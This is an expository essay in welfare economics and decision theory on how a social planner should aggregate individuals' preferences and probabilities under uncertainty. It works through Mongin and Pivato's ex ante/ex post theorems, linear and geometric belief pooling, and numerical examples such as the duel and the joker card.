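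Mongin and Pivato start from rankings alone, without stipulating that the coin is fair. They assume that the planner and each member can rank all prospects without gaps, cycles or sudden jumps, and that each member prefers a higher payoff to a lower one. Any probabilities must be derived from these rankings, as in Savage's theory. Anscombe and Aumann's better-known 1963 framework instead represents part of the uncertainty as lotteries with known probabilities.

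A ranking of whole prospects also contains *conditional preferences*. We can find out how the planner ranks two coin bets if E occurs by seeing which it prefers when both pay the same if E does not occur. Its preference might depend on those shared payoffs. For instance, a planner that wants the members to have equal expectations will tend to favour member 2 in the wet state if member 1 does well in the dry one. A ranking is *separable* if the payoffs that two prospects share never affect how it compares them. In a 2016 working paper on the same framework, Mongin and Pivato describe this as a limited form of Savage's sure-thing principle.

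A further condition, *invariance*, requires the conditional ranking of coin bets to be the same in wet and dry weather, or the conditional ranking of weather bets to be the same after heads and after tails. If both hold for a member, that member thinks the coin and the weather carry no information about each other. A coin toss meets this condition, but a rain gauge, however accurate, does not, because its reading is evidence about whether the summer is wet. Both main theorems assume this independence for every member, so the second source of uncertainty cannot be evidence about the first.

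### Four kinds of unanimity

The ex ante Pareto principle applies while both parts of the state are unknown, and the ex post principle applies once both are known. There are also two stages in between, when only one part is known. The *objective interim Pareto principle* applies when the weather is known but the result of the coin toss is not. If every member then likes one prospect at least as much as another, the planner must too, and if some member also strictly prefers it, so must the planner. The *subjective interim Pareto principle* imposes the same requirements when the result of the coin toss is known but the weather is not. Given E, the choice between plan D and the safe plan falls under the objective principle. Given heads, the choice between plan A and the safe plan falls under the subjective one.

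The definitions treat s and o alike, so nothing yet makes the coin more objective than the weather. The difference appears only in the theorems, which show that the planner and all the members have the same probabilities for o but may differ about s. Mongin and Pivato call a source of uncertainty objective when everyone's probabilities for it agree. They cannot mean more by it, because they start only from preferences, which can show only whether people's probabilities agree.

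This sense of "objective" requires only agreement, not accuracy. If the planner and all the members wrongly believed that the coin lands on heads 70% of the time, the coin would still count as objective. If the coin were fair but member 1 thought it favoured heads and member 2 thought it favoured tails, the coin would not count as objective, and no planner could satisfy the assumptions of either theorem. The theorems therefore assume agreement about the coin and show what a planner can do with it.

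### Each criterion on its own

Mongin and Pivato first work out what the two criteria imply separately. In Proposition 1, each member's conditional preferences are separable and invariant for both sources. Each member must then maximise a subjective expected utility of the form

Uᵢ = Σₛ Σₒ pᵢ(s)·qᵢ(o)·uᵢ(s, o)

where pᵢ(s) and qᵢ(o) are member i's probabilities for the weather and the coin. They multiply because the member regards the two sources as independent. If the planner also satisfies the ex ante Pareto principle, its value for a prospect is some increasing function F of the members' expected utilities. It could be their sum, or the sum of their square roots, which favours equal expectations. The planner needs no probabilities of its own.

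Proposition 2 moves these conditions from the members to the planner and replaces the ex ante Pareto principle with the ex post one. Now it is the planner who maximises an expected value:

W = Σₛ Σₒ p(s)·q(o)·V(s, o)

Here V, the planner's welfare function, can be any function that increases with each member's payoff. The members' probabilities don't appear in the formula, and the members need not have any.

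Proposition 3 restates the clash by showing that a planner that satisfies the ex ante Pareto principle and ranks outcomes in the same way in every state must have the same probabilities as every member, for both the weather and the coin. The result comes from an earlier paper, *Ranking multidimensional alternatives and uncertain prospects*, in which Mongin and Pivato (2015) also ask whether it is an impossibility result. They report that the philosopher John Broome treats shared probabilities as a demanding condition that people can meet, while Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont conclude that the planner cannot satisfy both requirements. The answer depends on whether the probabilities already reflect evidence. If they do, agreement is less surprising, but if people form them before seeing any evidence, there is little reason to expect it.

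Each of the two main theorems assumes one criterion in full and as much of the other as possible without reintroducing the conflict between them.

### A planner without probabilities for the weather

Theorem 1 begins with everything in Proposition 1, including the ex ante Pareto principle. It adds that the planner's ranking is separable in both sources, and that the planner ranks weather bets in the same way whichever side the coin lands on. The planner's value for a prospect must then be

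W = Σᵢ Σₛ Σₒ q(o)·pᵢ(s)·uᵢ(s, o)

Everyone shares the coin probabilities q, while each member has their own pᵢ for the weather. The planner has no p(s). The function F is now a sum, as in Harsanyi's theorem, because separability rules out a concern for equal expectations.

In the example, this planner values plan A at 16, plan D at 14 and the safe plan at 12, and so ranks them in the same order as both members. The planner must accept every unanimous preference, including those that rest on offsetting disagreements. Mongin and Pivato acknowledge that the objection from spurious unanimity applies in full to this planner.

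Once the weather is known, the planner ranks outcomes by Σᵢ pᵢ(s)·uᵢ, so member i's weight in state s is the probability that member i gave to s. (This assumes that uᵢ already includes any fixed weight the planner gives member i.) These are the shifting weights that Hammond thought indefensible, and they can reverse the planner's ranking of coin bets. Suppose a change gives member 1 two more units on heads and takes three from member 2. The planner accepts the change given E, when its value is ½(0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 3) = 0.5, but rejects it given not E, when its value is ½(0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 3) = −1.

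Corollary 1 closes this gap by requiring the planner to rank coin bets the same way whatever the weather. The members' relative weights must then be the same in both states. In the example, they are four to one if E occurs and one to four if it doesn't. These ratios can match only if the members agree about the weather. The corollary proves that, in general, all the pᵢ must be equal.

Splitting the uncertainty into two sources improves on earlier proposals that let the planner's ranking of outcomes vary with the state, because the planner keeps its probabilities for the coin.

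### A planner with its own probabilities

Theorem 2 begins with everything in Proposition 2, so the planner has its own probabilities for the weather and the coin. It adds that the members' conditional preferences are separable and invariant, and that the planner satisfies the objective interim Pareto principle. The members again maximise subjective expected utility with shared coin probabilities q and their own pᵢ for the weather, while the planner's value for a prospect is

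W = Σₛ Σₒ p(s)·q(o)·[r₁u₁(s, o) + … + rₙuₙ(s, o)]

This is the ex post criterion with a weighted sum of utilities as its welfare function. The weights rᵢ are positive and don't depend on the state. The planner's ranking uniquely determines p and q, and also the relative weights once each member's utility has a fixed unit.

With equal weights and p(E) = 0.5, the planner values plan A at 10, the safe plan at 12 and plan D at 14. It overrules the members on plan A but follows them in preferring plan D to the safe plan. Its preference for plan D doesn't depend on its probability for E or on its weights, because plan D is worth 7 to each member in either kind of weather. The planner also follows the members on any bet that depends only on the coin. If all the members want such a bet, they want it given E and given not E, so the planner must want it in both cases and therefore also before it knows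 the weather.

Corollary 2 shows how little could be added. Under the assumptions of Theorem 2, three conditions are equivalent:

- The planner satisfies the subjective interim Pareto principle.
- Every member has the planner's probabilities for the weather.
- The planner satisfies the ex ante Pareto principle.

If the coin lands on heads, only the weather is still uncertain, and a planner that must follow unanimous preferences about it faces the original problem again. Both members prefer plan A to the safe plan, but the planner, with p(E) = 0.5, does not.

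In the working paper, Mongin and Pivato call Theorem 2 their preferred solution. It avoids spurious unanimity because, where everyone has the same probabilities, disagreements about probabilities cannot offset disagreements about values. It also avoids what they call complementary ignorance, where members agree only because each lacks information that another has. The published version is more reserved and concludes that one must still choose between a mainly ex ante and a mainly ex post solution.

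A planner might try to find a middle ground between using exact probabilities and using none by admitting that it is unsure which probabilities to use. Nakamura (2025) tests this idea in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* In his model, each agent assigns a tolerance c(p) to every possible probability distribution p. The tolerance is zero for the distributions the agent finds most plausible and larger for those it finds less plausible. The agent considers one prospect at least as good as another if, under every p, the first prospect's expected utility is no more than c(p) below the second's. Some pairs of prospects may therefore be unranked.

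Even this planner has to ignore someone unless some distribution is most plausible to all the members. Nakamura assumes that for each member there is a pair of outcomes between which only that member has a preference. He proves that if the planner fully respects unanimity, the planner's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities, with weights αᵢ that may be zero, and c₀(p) ≥ αᵢ·cᵢ(p) for every member i and every distribution p. Here c₀ is the planner's tolerance and cᵢ is member i's. Suppose that member 1 finds only p(E) = 0.8 most plausible and member 2 only p(E) = 0.79. At every p, at least one of them has a positive tolerance, so if both weights were positive, the planner's tolerance would be positive everywhere. The model forbids this because some distribution must be most plausible to the planner. So one member gets a weight of zero, even though the two almost agree.

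### How the proofs work

Theorem 2 in effect applies Harsanyi's argument to the case where E has occurred. The coin can then decide the "together" and "apart" lotteries, and the planner's value for an outcome again splits into one part for each member. The disputed probability of E doesn't affect the argument, because E has already happened.

The members' coin probabilities must also match the planner's. When two prospects differ only in what member 1 gets if E occurs, the other member is indifferent between them, so the planner must rank them as member 1 does. Member 1 gives a unit of utility a weight of p₁(E)·q₁(heads) on heads and p₁(E)·q₁(tails) on tails. The planner's weights are r₁·p(E)·q(heads) and r₁·p(E)·q(tails). The two rankings agree only if the ratio of the heads weight to the tails weight is the same for both, which makes q₁ equal to q. The probabilities of E cancel in these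 ratios, which is why the theorem places no constraint on how p(E) relates to p₁(E).

That sketch assumes the units of utility, but Mongin and Pivato have to derive them from rankings, which they do using the mathematics of separability. In Theorem 1, the planner's ranking is separable in each member's payoffs, in the payoffs for each kind of weather, and in the payoffs for each side of the coin. These groups overlap. For example, the payoffs for E and the payoffs for heads both include the payoffs for E with heads. The economist W. M. Gorman proved that when two overlapping groups are separable, so is their overlap. One can show by similar reasoning that every group of payoffs is separable. A theorem of Gérard Debreu then implies that the ranking can be represented by a sum with one term for each member in each state.

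The remaining step is to compare coefficients. In that sum, member i's utility in state (s, o) has the coefficient aᵢ·pᵢ(s)·qᵢ(o), for some positive constant aᵢ. Since the planner ranks weather bets in the same way after heads and after tails, it must also weigh the members against each other in the same way:

q₁(heads) / q₂(heads) = q₁(tails) / q₂(tails)

Each member's probabilities for heads and tails sum to 1, so this makes q₁ and q₂ equal. Applying the same reasoning to the weather gives Corollary 1.

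### Should better forecasters count for more?

Mongin and Pivato offer two defences of the shifting weights in Theorem 1. First, the members who gave the actual state the highest probability predicted better and presumably prepared better for it, which may deserve a reward. Second, the members themselves might endorse the weights, because their probabilities express how much each state matters to them. But poor predictors are likely to be less well prepared and may need compensation. Mongin and Pivato add that rewarding good predictors and compensating poor ones both conflict with a third intuition, that social ethics should not depend on whose beliefs were correct or lucky. They leave the matter open.

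The argument from preparation is weak because good preparation already brings a reward. If member 1 bought land that does well in wet weather, member 1 earns more in a wet decade without any help from the planner. Extra weight adds to this reward and applies to every later decision.

The weights can also become extreme. Suppose the state records each of ten summers separately, and both members treat the summers as independent. Member 1 gives each summer an 80% chance of being wet, and member 2 gives each a 20% chance. After ten wet summers, member 1's weight is 4¹⁰, or more than a million, times member 2's. Member 1 has clearly been the better forecaster, but it is hard to believe that member 2's welfare should therefore count for almost nothing.

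A better defence of the weights is that both members consent to them. Each gives up influence in states they consider unlikely and gains it in states they consider likely, so both welcome the arrangement in advance. But they welcome it for the same reason they welcome plan A, which is that each expects to be right. Someone who thinks this kind of agreement should not bind the planner has no reason to accept it as a justification for the weights.

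### The price of Theorem 2

Theorem 2 is a problem for planners who care about equality. If, given E, a fair coin decides which member gets 10 and which gets nothing, both members prefer this to getting 4.9 each, so the objective interim Pareto principle requires the planner to prefer it too. The planner that Adler and Sanchirico defend would overrule them. The sum of utilities in Theorem 2 comes from respect for unanimity about the coin, not from the planner's use of its own probabilities, which Proposition 2 allows with any welfare function that rises with the payoffs. A planner who cares about equality can therefore keep its own probabilities and also reject unanimity about the coin.

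The theorems also assume that every array of payoffs is available, but real options are far more limited. Mongin and Pivato say that they make this assumption only to simplify the mathematics, but it matters, because a planner with a short list of options may never encounter the clash. For example, the planner with p(E) = 0.8 and a weight of three quarters on member 1 agrees with both members as long as plan A and the safe plan are the only options. If plan D is added, the planner values it at 7 and plan A at 6.5, and so ranks D above A, although both members prefer A.

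In their earlier paper, Mongin and Pivato go further and suggest that it seems nonsensical to rank prospects that could not exist. Crops depend on the weather, and what some people receive depends on what others earn, so some combinations of payoffs are impossible. They show that the theory of separability also works on smaller domains. Roughly, it must be possible to change each payoff a little without changing the others, and to move gradually from any available array to any other, even while holding one payoff fixed. A budget that limits the total payoff in each state can satisfy these conditions, but a fixed total that the members have to divide exactly cannot, because no member's payoff can change alone.

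On such a domain, Proposition 3 also requires the same outcomes to be possible in every state. This is less demanding if the payoffs are utilities, because different states then only have to allow equally good outcomes, not identical ones. Still, a flood that destroys everyone's land may leave no outcome as good as an ordinary harvest.

### Finding a source that everyone accepts

Theorem 2 requires some uncertainty that everyone judges alike, and Mongin and Pivato assume that the state is already divided into s and o. Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, look for events within the disputed uncertainty that people still judge alike. They build on Henri Poincaré's explanation of why people agree on the probabilities in roulette without knowing exactly how the wheel will move. People with quite different beliefs about a continuous quantity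 will assign nearly the same probabilities to its later decimal digits.

Take rainfall next summer as a fraction of some maximum. Suppose that member 1's probability density rises in a straight line from zero, and member 2's falls in a straight line to zero. Member 1 gives a 75% chance that rainfall will exceed half the maximum, and member 2 gives 25%. Their probabilities that a given decimal digit will be even are much closer:

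| Digit | Member 1 | Member 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Second | 0.495 | 0.505 |
| Third | 0.4995 | 0.5005 |

A late digit can thus replace the coin. Pivato and Tchouante apply a Pareto principle only to sequences of bets on which the members' probabilities converge in this way, and only to preferences that persist in the limit. If all the members share such a preference, the planner must not end up with the opposite one. They prove that a planner satisfies this principle exactly when its utility for outcomes is a weighted sum of the members' utilities, with some weights possibly zero. The proof assumes that all the members rank at least one pair of lotteries the same way, and that beliefs are smooth enough for the convergence to occur. Like Theorem 2, the principle does not constrain the planner's probabilities.

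This makes the assumption of a shared source easier to accept. People who disagree about a dam need to agree only on details too fine for any of them to predict, not on any large fact about the river.

### Which probabilities should the planner use?

Theorem 2 requires the planner to give every kind of weather a positive probability but places no other restriction on p, so p need not be an average of the members' probabilities. Mongin and Pivato check this with a case where all the members share one probability distribution for the weather, the planner has a different one, and all the assumptions still hold.

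That case goes well beyond plan A. Suppose both members give E a probability of 0.8 and the planner gives it 0.2, and consider a plan that gives each member 10 if E occurs and nothing otherwise. Each member values the plan at 8 and prefers it to the safe plan. A planner with equal weights values it at 0.2 × 20 = 4, against 12 for the safe plan, and rejects it. The members agree on the probability of E, they want the same outcome, and neither can end up better off than the other. Neither spurious unanimity nor inequality can therefore justify the rejection, so its justification depends on whether the planner has good grounds for giving E a probability of 0.2.

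Mongin and Pivato see the lack of any connection between p and the pᵢ as an advantage, because a fixed formula for combining the members' beliefs can give the wrong answer when those members have different information. Pivato and Tchouante defend the separation more generally. They argue that choosing a welfare function is an ethical problem and choosing the group's beliefs is an epistemic one, so there is no reason for one theorem to solve both.

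That is a sensible division of labour, but it limits how much Theorem 2 can justify. The theorem shows that a planner can overrule the members about the weather while remaining coherent and respecting their agreement about the coin. A planner satisfies the assumptions whether it bases its 0.2 on a century of rainfall records or picks the number at random.

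## Must the planner's probabilities be an average of the members'?

One safeguard against a planner that picks its probabilities at random is to build them from the members' own. The simplest method is *linear pooling*, which sets the planner's probability for every event F to a weighted average of the members' probabilities:

p(F) = b₁p₁(F) + b₂p₂(F) + … + bₙpₙ(F), with b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ = 1

The weights bᵢ determine how much each member's beliefs count, and they can differ from the weights rᵢ on the members' welfare. In the running example, p(E) = 0.8b₁ + 0.2b₂, so a planner that weighs the members' welfare equally accepts plan B only if b₁ is above two thirds.

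Linear pooling looks like a mere compromise, but Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler derived it from a version of the Pareto principle.

### From agreed events to disputed ones

The *restricted Pareto condition* of Gilboa and colleagues requires the planner to be indifferent between two prospects if every member is indifferent between them and both depend only on events whose probabilities the members agree on. The condition therefore does not apply to plan A or to the duel. Gilboa and colleagues prove that, in Savage's framework, a planner satisfies it exactly when its utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities (plus a constant) and its probabilities are a weighted sum of the members' probabilities, with belief weights that add up to one.

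The result about utilities is Harsanyi's theorem again, because bets on agreed events work like lotteries. The result about probabilities is more surprising. The condition concerns only events on which the members agree, but it also determines how the planner must treat events on which they disagree, because one can build agreed events out of disputed ones.

Let E be ten wet summers, as before, and let Q be a strong earthquake in the same period. Suppose that member 1 gives each event a probability of 0.8, and member 2 gives each 0.2. There is also a fair coin that everyone, including the planner, considers unrelated to both. Let H be the event that the coin lands on heads and E occurs, or that it lands on tails and Q does not occur. Member 1's probability for H is ½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.2 = ½, and member 2's is ½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0.8 = ½. Both members are therefore indifferent between winning a prize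 if H occurs and winning it if H does not occur. The planner must be indifferent too, so it must also give H a probability of one half:

½·p(E) + ½·[1 − p(Q)] = ½, and so p(E) = p(Q).

The same argument works for any two events that each member considers equally likely, so the planner's probability for an event can depend only on the members' probabilities for that event. A coin flip can also determine which of two events settles a bet. Each person's probability of winning is then the average of that person's probabilities for the two events. So the rule that turns the members' probabilities into the planner's must preserve averages. Since it must also give an impossible event zero, it has to be a weighted sum. Gilboa and colleagues replace the coin with suitable events, which a theorem of Lyapunov's guarantees exist as long as events can be divided ever more finely.

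They hope their theorem will have some political value. If there were no way to combine everyone's preferences, a president with a narrow majority might feel free to ignore everyone else. But the restricted condition alone allows negative weights, or a planner that copies one member, and further conditions are needed to rule these out.

Other conditions also lead to averaging. *Utilitarian Aggregation with Heterogeneous Beliefs* derives averages of both beliefs and utilities from a condition under which unanimity counts only relative to beliefs that society could consider reasonable. Exact agreement about probabilities is rare, but *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that if Pareto conditions hold only approximately, the planner's utilities and probabilities are still approximately linear combinations of the members'.

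The earthquake example also reveals a weakness in the restricted Pareto condition. Suppose member 1 is a meteorologist and member 2 is a seismologist. A sensible planner would then set p(E) near 0.8 and p(Q) near 0.2, but the condition requires p(E) and p(Q) to be equal, because linear pooling uses the same weights for every subject. It is also unclear why the planner should defer to the members about H, since they agree on it only because their disagreements about rain and earthquakes offset each other. The condition was meant to exclude cases much like this.

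### Alice, Bob and the joker

Mongin and Pivato show with an example that the restricted condition does not guard against complementary ignorance. Someone draws a card from a shuffled pack with one joker. Alice and Bob will share the winnings of a bet either on a suit card or on the joker, so their interests coincide. They start with the same probabilities. Then Alice privately learns that the card is not black, and Bob privately learns that it is not red.

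| | Red suit | Joker | Black suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both, at the start | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Alice, after her news | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Bob, after his news | 0 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Equal average of Alice and Bob | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| Both pieces of news together | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The card is neither black nor red, so it must be the joker. But Alice and Bob both give a suit card a probability of 0.96 and prefer to bet on it. Because they agree on this probability, the restricted condition leads the planner to mistakenly prefer that bet too, as does the full ex ante Pareto principle. Linear pooling gives the joker a probability of 0.04, whatever the weights.

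Anyone who sees the two sets of probabilities can work out the card, since the zeros show what Alice and Bob have learned. As Pivato and Tchouante point out, a planner who knows enough about the members' beliefs to apply the restricted condition already knows enough to combine their information.

The problem does not depend on the zeros in the example. Suppose Alice's evidence is only a hundred times as likely if the card is not black as if it is, and Bob's is a hundred times as likely if the card is not red as if it is. Each then gives the joker a probability of about 0.039, and so does their average. If their evidence is independent given the type of card, combining it raises the joker's probability to about 0.67. The joker is then the better bet, although neither Alice nor Bob thinks so.

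A defender of linear pooling can reply that the rule is meant for *priors*, the probabilities people hold before they receive private information. The planner should average Alice's and Bob's priors, infer what each has learned since, and update the average accordingly. That gives the joker a probability of 1. Mongin and Pivato answer that the averaging is unnecessary, because the inference alone identifies the card. They add that the distinction between priors and *posteriors*, the probabilities people hold after receiving evidence, is partly conventional. What counts as a prior depends on what one treats as background knowledge, and the beliefs that matter for public decisions are usually posteriors.

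The first answer works only because the evidence is conclusive. With weaker evidence and different priors, the planner would still have to combine the priors and could do so by averaging. The second answer is more damaging because it leaves the planner with no clear time at which to take the average. Mongin and Pivato prefer to distinguish posteriors that reveal people's evidence to the planner from those that do not. On that view, linear pooling is at best a way to handle any disagreement that remains after the planner has extracted all the evidence it can.

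### Averaging before or after the news

Linear pooling also causes trouble when everyone receives the same information. Under Bayes's rule, a person who learns that some states are false keeps the ratios between the probabilities of the remaining states. *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich 2021) uses a version of the duel to show that a planner who averages the members' current beliefs breaks this rule. There are three possible states: gentleman 1 is the stronger fighter, gentleman 2 is the stronger fighter, or the two are equally strong but gentleman 2 has a better weapon. Both gentlemen then learn that the third state is false.

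| | 1 stronger | 2 stronger | 2 better armed | 1 stronger, after the news | 2 stronger, after the news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentleman 1 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Gentleman 2 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Equal average | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.28 |

Before the news, the planner gives the first two states probabilities of 0.50 and 0.10. After it, Bayes's rule requires the planner to give the first state 0.50/0.60, or about 0.83, but averaging the gentlemen's updated beliefs gives 0.72. The difference can change the decision. In Dietrich's example, the gentlemen's average utility is 0.5 if gentleman 1 wins, −2 if gentleman 2 wins and 0 if they do not fight. The duel's expected utility is about 0.08 if the planner averages the beliefs before updating, but −0.19 if it averages them afterwards. Someone who can delay the news until after the planner has decided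 can therefore influence the decision. Dietrich adds that a group whose preferences evolve in this way cannot carry out stable plans, and that others can exploit it through a series of bets.

The gap arises because gentleman 1 thought the news 90% likely, while gentleman 2 thought it 30% likely. Updating the average therefore gives gentleman 1's beliefs three times the weight of gentleman 2's, whereas averaging again after the news weights them equally. A planner can avoid the inconsistency by averaging only once and then updating its own probabilities, which shifts weight towards whoever predicted the evidence better. The ex ante planner's welfare weights shift by the same arithmetic, but the shift is much easier to defend here because the better forecaster gains influence over the planner's view of the facts, not a larger claim to welfare. The planner still has to decide when to take its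 one average, and the duel shows that the date matters.

### Geometric pooling

Dietrich proposes multiplying the members' probabilities instead of adding them. *Geometric pooling* gives each state the probability

p(s) = k · p₁(s)^b₁ · p₂(s)^b₂ · … · pₙ(s)^bₙ

where the weights are not negative and add up to one, and the constant k makes the probabilities sum to 1. With equal weights and two members, the planner takes the square root of the product of their probabilities for each state and then rescales. In the duel this gives 0.50, 0.12 and 0.37 before the news, and 0.80 and 0.20 after it, whether the planner pools first or updates first. The order doesn't matter because the ratio between the planner's probabilities for two states depends only on the members' ratios for the same two states, and Bayes's rule leaves those unchanged.

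Dietrich proves that this is essentially the only way to stay consistent. He considers rules that apply to every possible combination of the members' beliefs, with at least three states, and imposes three conditions:

- When everyone learns that some event has occurred, the planner's new preferences follow from its old ones by Bayes's rule.
- If the members agree on the probability of every event and are all indifferent between two prospects, the planner is indifferent too.
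- The planner's preferences change smoothly as the members' preferences change.

With the members' utilities held fixed, a planner satisfies all three exactly when it adds up utilities with weights and pools beliefs geometrically. (With only two states, linear pooling also qualifies, because any news then settles the matter.)

Dietrich deliberately makes the second condition weaker than that of Gilboa and colleagues, arguing that people can agree on a single probability for conflicting reasons. Some might expect Brexit to harm the British economy because they think the government's advisers said it would and were right. Others might expect the same harm because they think the advisers said it would not and were wrong. If people agree on the probability of every event, including what the advisers said and whether they were right, their reasons cannot conflict in this way. Dietrich conjectures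 that a planner who kept both the stronger condition of Gilboa and colleagues and consistency over time would have to take all its probabilities from one member. Its pool would have to be both linear and geometric, which is possible for all beliefs only if one member has all the weight.

Geometric pooling also solves the original card puzzle. Alice assigns zero probability to black and Bob assigns zero to red, so both products are zero and the joker gets a probability of 1. More generally, if every member's beliefs have some weight, the planner responds correctly when only one member learns that an event has occurred.

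Geometric pooling does less well when evidence falls short of proof. In the version of the card example without zeros, geometric pooling with equal weights gives the joker a probability of about 0.17, which is better than the linear pool's 0.04 but far from the correct 0.67, because a weight of one half counts only half of each person's private evidence. Now suppose that Alice and Bob have the same probabilities as in that version but no private evidence, and have interpreted the same facts differently. The geometric pool still gives the joker 0.17, four times the probability that either of them gives it, and it is hard to see why their disagreement about red and black should make the joker more likely.

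The geometric pool's result also depends on how the planner lists the states. If the planner merges red and black into a single "suit card" state, Alice and Bob agree completely and the geometric pool gives the joker 0.04. Linear pooling gives 0.04 with either list. Dietrich recognises this advantage but replies that people's beliefs tend to change when they become aware of finer distinctions, so linear pooling is not stable in practice either. That is a fair reply when a new description leads people to revise their beliefs, but here Alice and Bob's beliefs stay the same and only the planner's list changes.

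If a member gives a state probability zero, the planner must do so too, however small that member's weight. This is helpful if the member knows that the state is ruled out, as Alice does. But if the member is just being stubborn, no later evidence can raise the planner's probability for the wrongly excluded state above zero. Dietrich assumes that all the members consider at least one state in common possible, on the grounds that no rational person rules out the truth. A planner that acts for real people would want some check that they haven't ruled it out.

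### Leaving the planner's beliefs free

Both forms of pooling fail because they apply one formula to private evidence, shared evidence and plain differences of opinion. Theorem 2 of Mongin and Pivato avoids this by leaving the planner's probabilities unconstrained, but it requires a source of uncertainty, such as a coin toss, to which everyone assigns the same probabilities from the start. Two later results do not need such a source.

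*Bayesian social aggregation with accumulating evidence* (Pivato 2022) models the world as a random process that unfolds over time. The members disagree about the laws that govern it and update their beliefs as they watch. Pivato's "eventual Pareto" principle requires the planner to respect a unanimous preference only if it remains stable in the long run as the evidence comes in. The preference for Plan A does not, because once the summers have turned out wet or dry, one of the two members wants the safe plan instead. Alice and Bob's preference for the suit bet would likewise end when someone turned over the card. Pivato proves that the principle makes the planner a utilitarian but requires only a weak compatibility between the planner's beliefs and the members'. Roughly, everyone's beliefs must leave some common possibilities open.

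Pivato and Tchouante neither assume this condition nor wait for evidence. They rely on bets about late decimal digits, as in the rainfall example, because the members still nearly agree about these digits after receiving private information. Suppose that member 1, who gave a 75% chance that rainfall would exceed half the maximum, learns that it will. Member 1's probability for that event rises to 1, but the probability that the third decimal digit is even moves only from 0.4995 to 0.4997, and the change is even smaller for later digits. In the limit, nobody's preferences about bets on late digits change at all, so giving members different information cannot produce a false consensus about these bets.

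Another of their theorems supposes that the planner must respect the members' unanimity only on events to which it gives the same probability as they do. The planner must still add up utilities, but its beliefs no longer have to be an average of the members'. In the earthquake example, a planner with p(E) = 0.8 and p(Q) = 0.2 gives H a probability of 0.8, while both members give it one half, so the planner need not share their indifference about H. Linear pooling therefore depends on requiring the planner to adopt every probability on which the members happen to agree. Harsanyi's sum of utilities requires only that the planner respect unanimity about some events to which everyone, including the planner, gives the same probability.

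Complementary ignorance can still arise when the planner is included in the agreement. Pivato and Tchouante describe a case in which the planner and two members each receive private information, and all three give the same event a probability of three quarters. Yet any two of the three pieces of information would together rule the event out. Late digits avoid this problem because people agree about them regardless of what anyone has learned.

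### Is the choice of beliefs free of ethics?

Pivato and Tchouante separate the ethical problem from the epistemic one on the grounds that different ways of combining beliefs suit different situations, and what makes one suitable may have nothing to do with what makes a welfare function right. They treat a group's attitude to uncertain probabilities as a third problem, one of prudence.

The case of the two scientists supports them. The seismologist's opinion should count for more than the meteorologist's when the planner estimates earthquake risk, but the seismologist's welfare should not count for more if an earthquake happens. Linear pooling partly allows for this, because its belief weights can differ from its welfare weights. But it cannot give the seismologist's opinion more weight on earthquakes and less on rain. It also cannot take account of evidence that neither scientist has, and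 a condition about respecting people's preferences is a strange reason to ignore such evidence.

Fairness is harder to separate from the choice of probability when the evidence does not settle that choice. Suppose the records support p(E) = 0.5 and p(E) = 0.7 equally well. The planner rejects plan B at 0.5 and accepts it at 0.7. At 0.7, the planner estimates that plan B is worth 9.8 to member 1 and 2.7 to member 2, compared with 6 each under the safe plan. Choosing 0.7 therefore helps member 1 and harms member 2, who can reasonably ask why the planner did not choose 0.5. Gilboa and colleagues appeal to the moral intuition that a majority should not disregard a minority's opinions or desires. If that is right, fairness may help to decide between probabilities that the evidence supports equally well, and an equal average of the members' probabilities is then a natural choice. Fairness is still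 no reason to prefer a probability that the evidence counts against.

### Bets with only two outcomes

Another of Pivato and Tchouante's results does constrain the planner's beliefs. Suppose that prospects can yield only two outcomes, x and y, and that the planner and all the members prefer x. Preferring one such prospect to another then means thinking it more likely to yield x. The result uses the condition that if every member considers one of these prospects at least as good as another, the planner must too. They prove that if the planner and the members all maximise expected utility, the planner satisfies this condition exactly when its probabilities are a weighted average of the members', with no negative weights. The condition does not constrain the welfare function.

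If a spinner has a 0.81 chance of landing on red, both members think red more likely than E, so the planner must think so too. Both also think E more likely than an outcome with a chance of 0.19, so the planner must agree with that as well. The same reasoning applies to any chance above 0.8 or below 0.2, so the planner's p(E) must lie in the range from 0.2 to 0.8. The condition also rules out the planner that gives E a probability of 0.2 when both members give it 0.8.

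*Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) describes this result as another foundation for linear pooling. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, derive a related result for people who consider a range of probabilities plausible. Whichever plausible distribution is picked from each member's range, the planner's range must include some average of those picked. If one member's range for an event is 0.6 to 0.8 and another's is 0.2 to 0.3, the planner cannot settle on 0.8 alone.

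Everyone wants the same outcome in a two-outcome bet, so disagreements about values cannot offset disagreements about probabilities. But complementary ignorance is still possible, as in Alice and Bob's bets, each of which can only be won or lost. The condition commits the planner to the suit card even though the joker is certain. Geometric pooling violates the condition in the card example and in the duel, where the pooled probabilities before the news were 0.50, 0.12 and 0.37. A weighted average of the gentlemen's beliefs can match the 0.50 only if the weights are nearly equal, and the second probability would then be 0.10 instead of 0.12.

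The condition is much more convincing once the members have shared everything they know. If their probabilities for E still range from 0.2 to 0.8, a planner that has seen only the same evidence would find it hard to justify 0.9. The planner needs evidence of its own to leave the range, and how far it can go depends on how strong that evidence is. For example, if the members all put E at 0.8, moving to 0.2 means lowering the odds on E from 4:1 to 1:4, which takes evidence sixteen times as probable if E is false as if it is true.

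## Where else could the planner's probabilities come from?

The simplest source is the planner's own judgement. Coherence alone doesn't limit that judgement. Most defenders of the ex post criterion want more than coherence, but Mongin found that at best they offer a "reasonable but rather vague" principle that the planner should take all relevant information into account. They leave open whether that information includes the members' own probabilities.

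A planner who follows that principle uses the probability that the available evidence best supports. If the records and everything else people know about the climate best support 0.5, the planner uses 0.5, even if its first guess was different. But evidence does not always support a single number. Pivato and Tchouante doubt that objective probabilities even exist for unique future events, such as a hypothetical war or financial crisis in 2060. Two planners could study the same evidence about such an event with equal care and still disagree.

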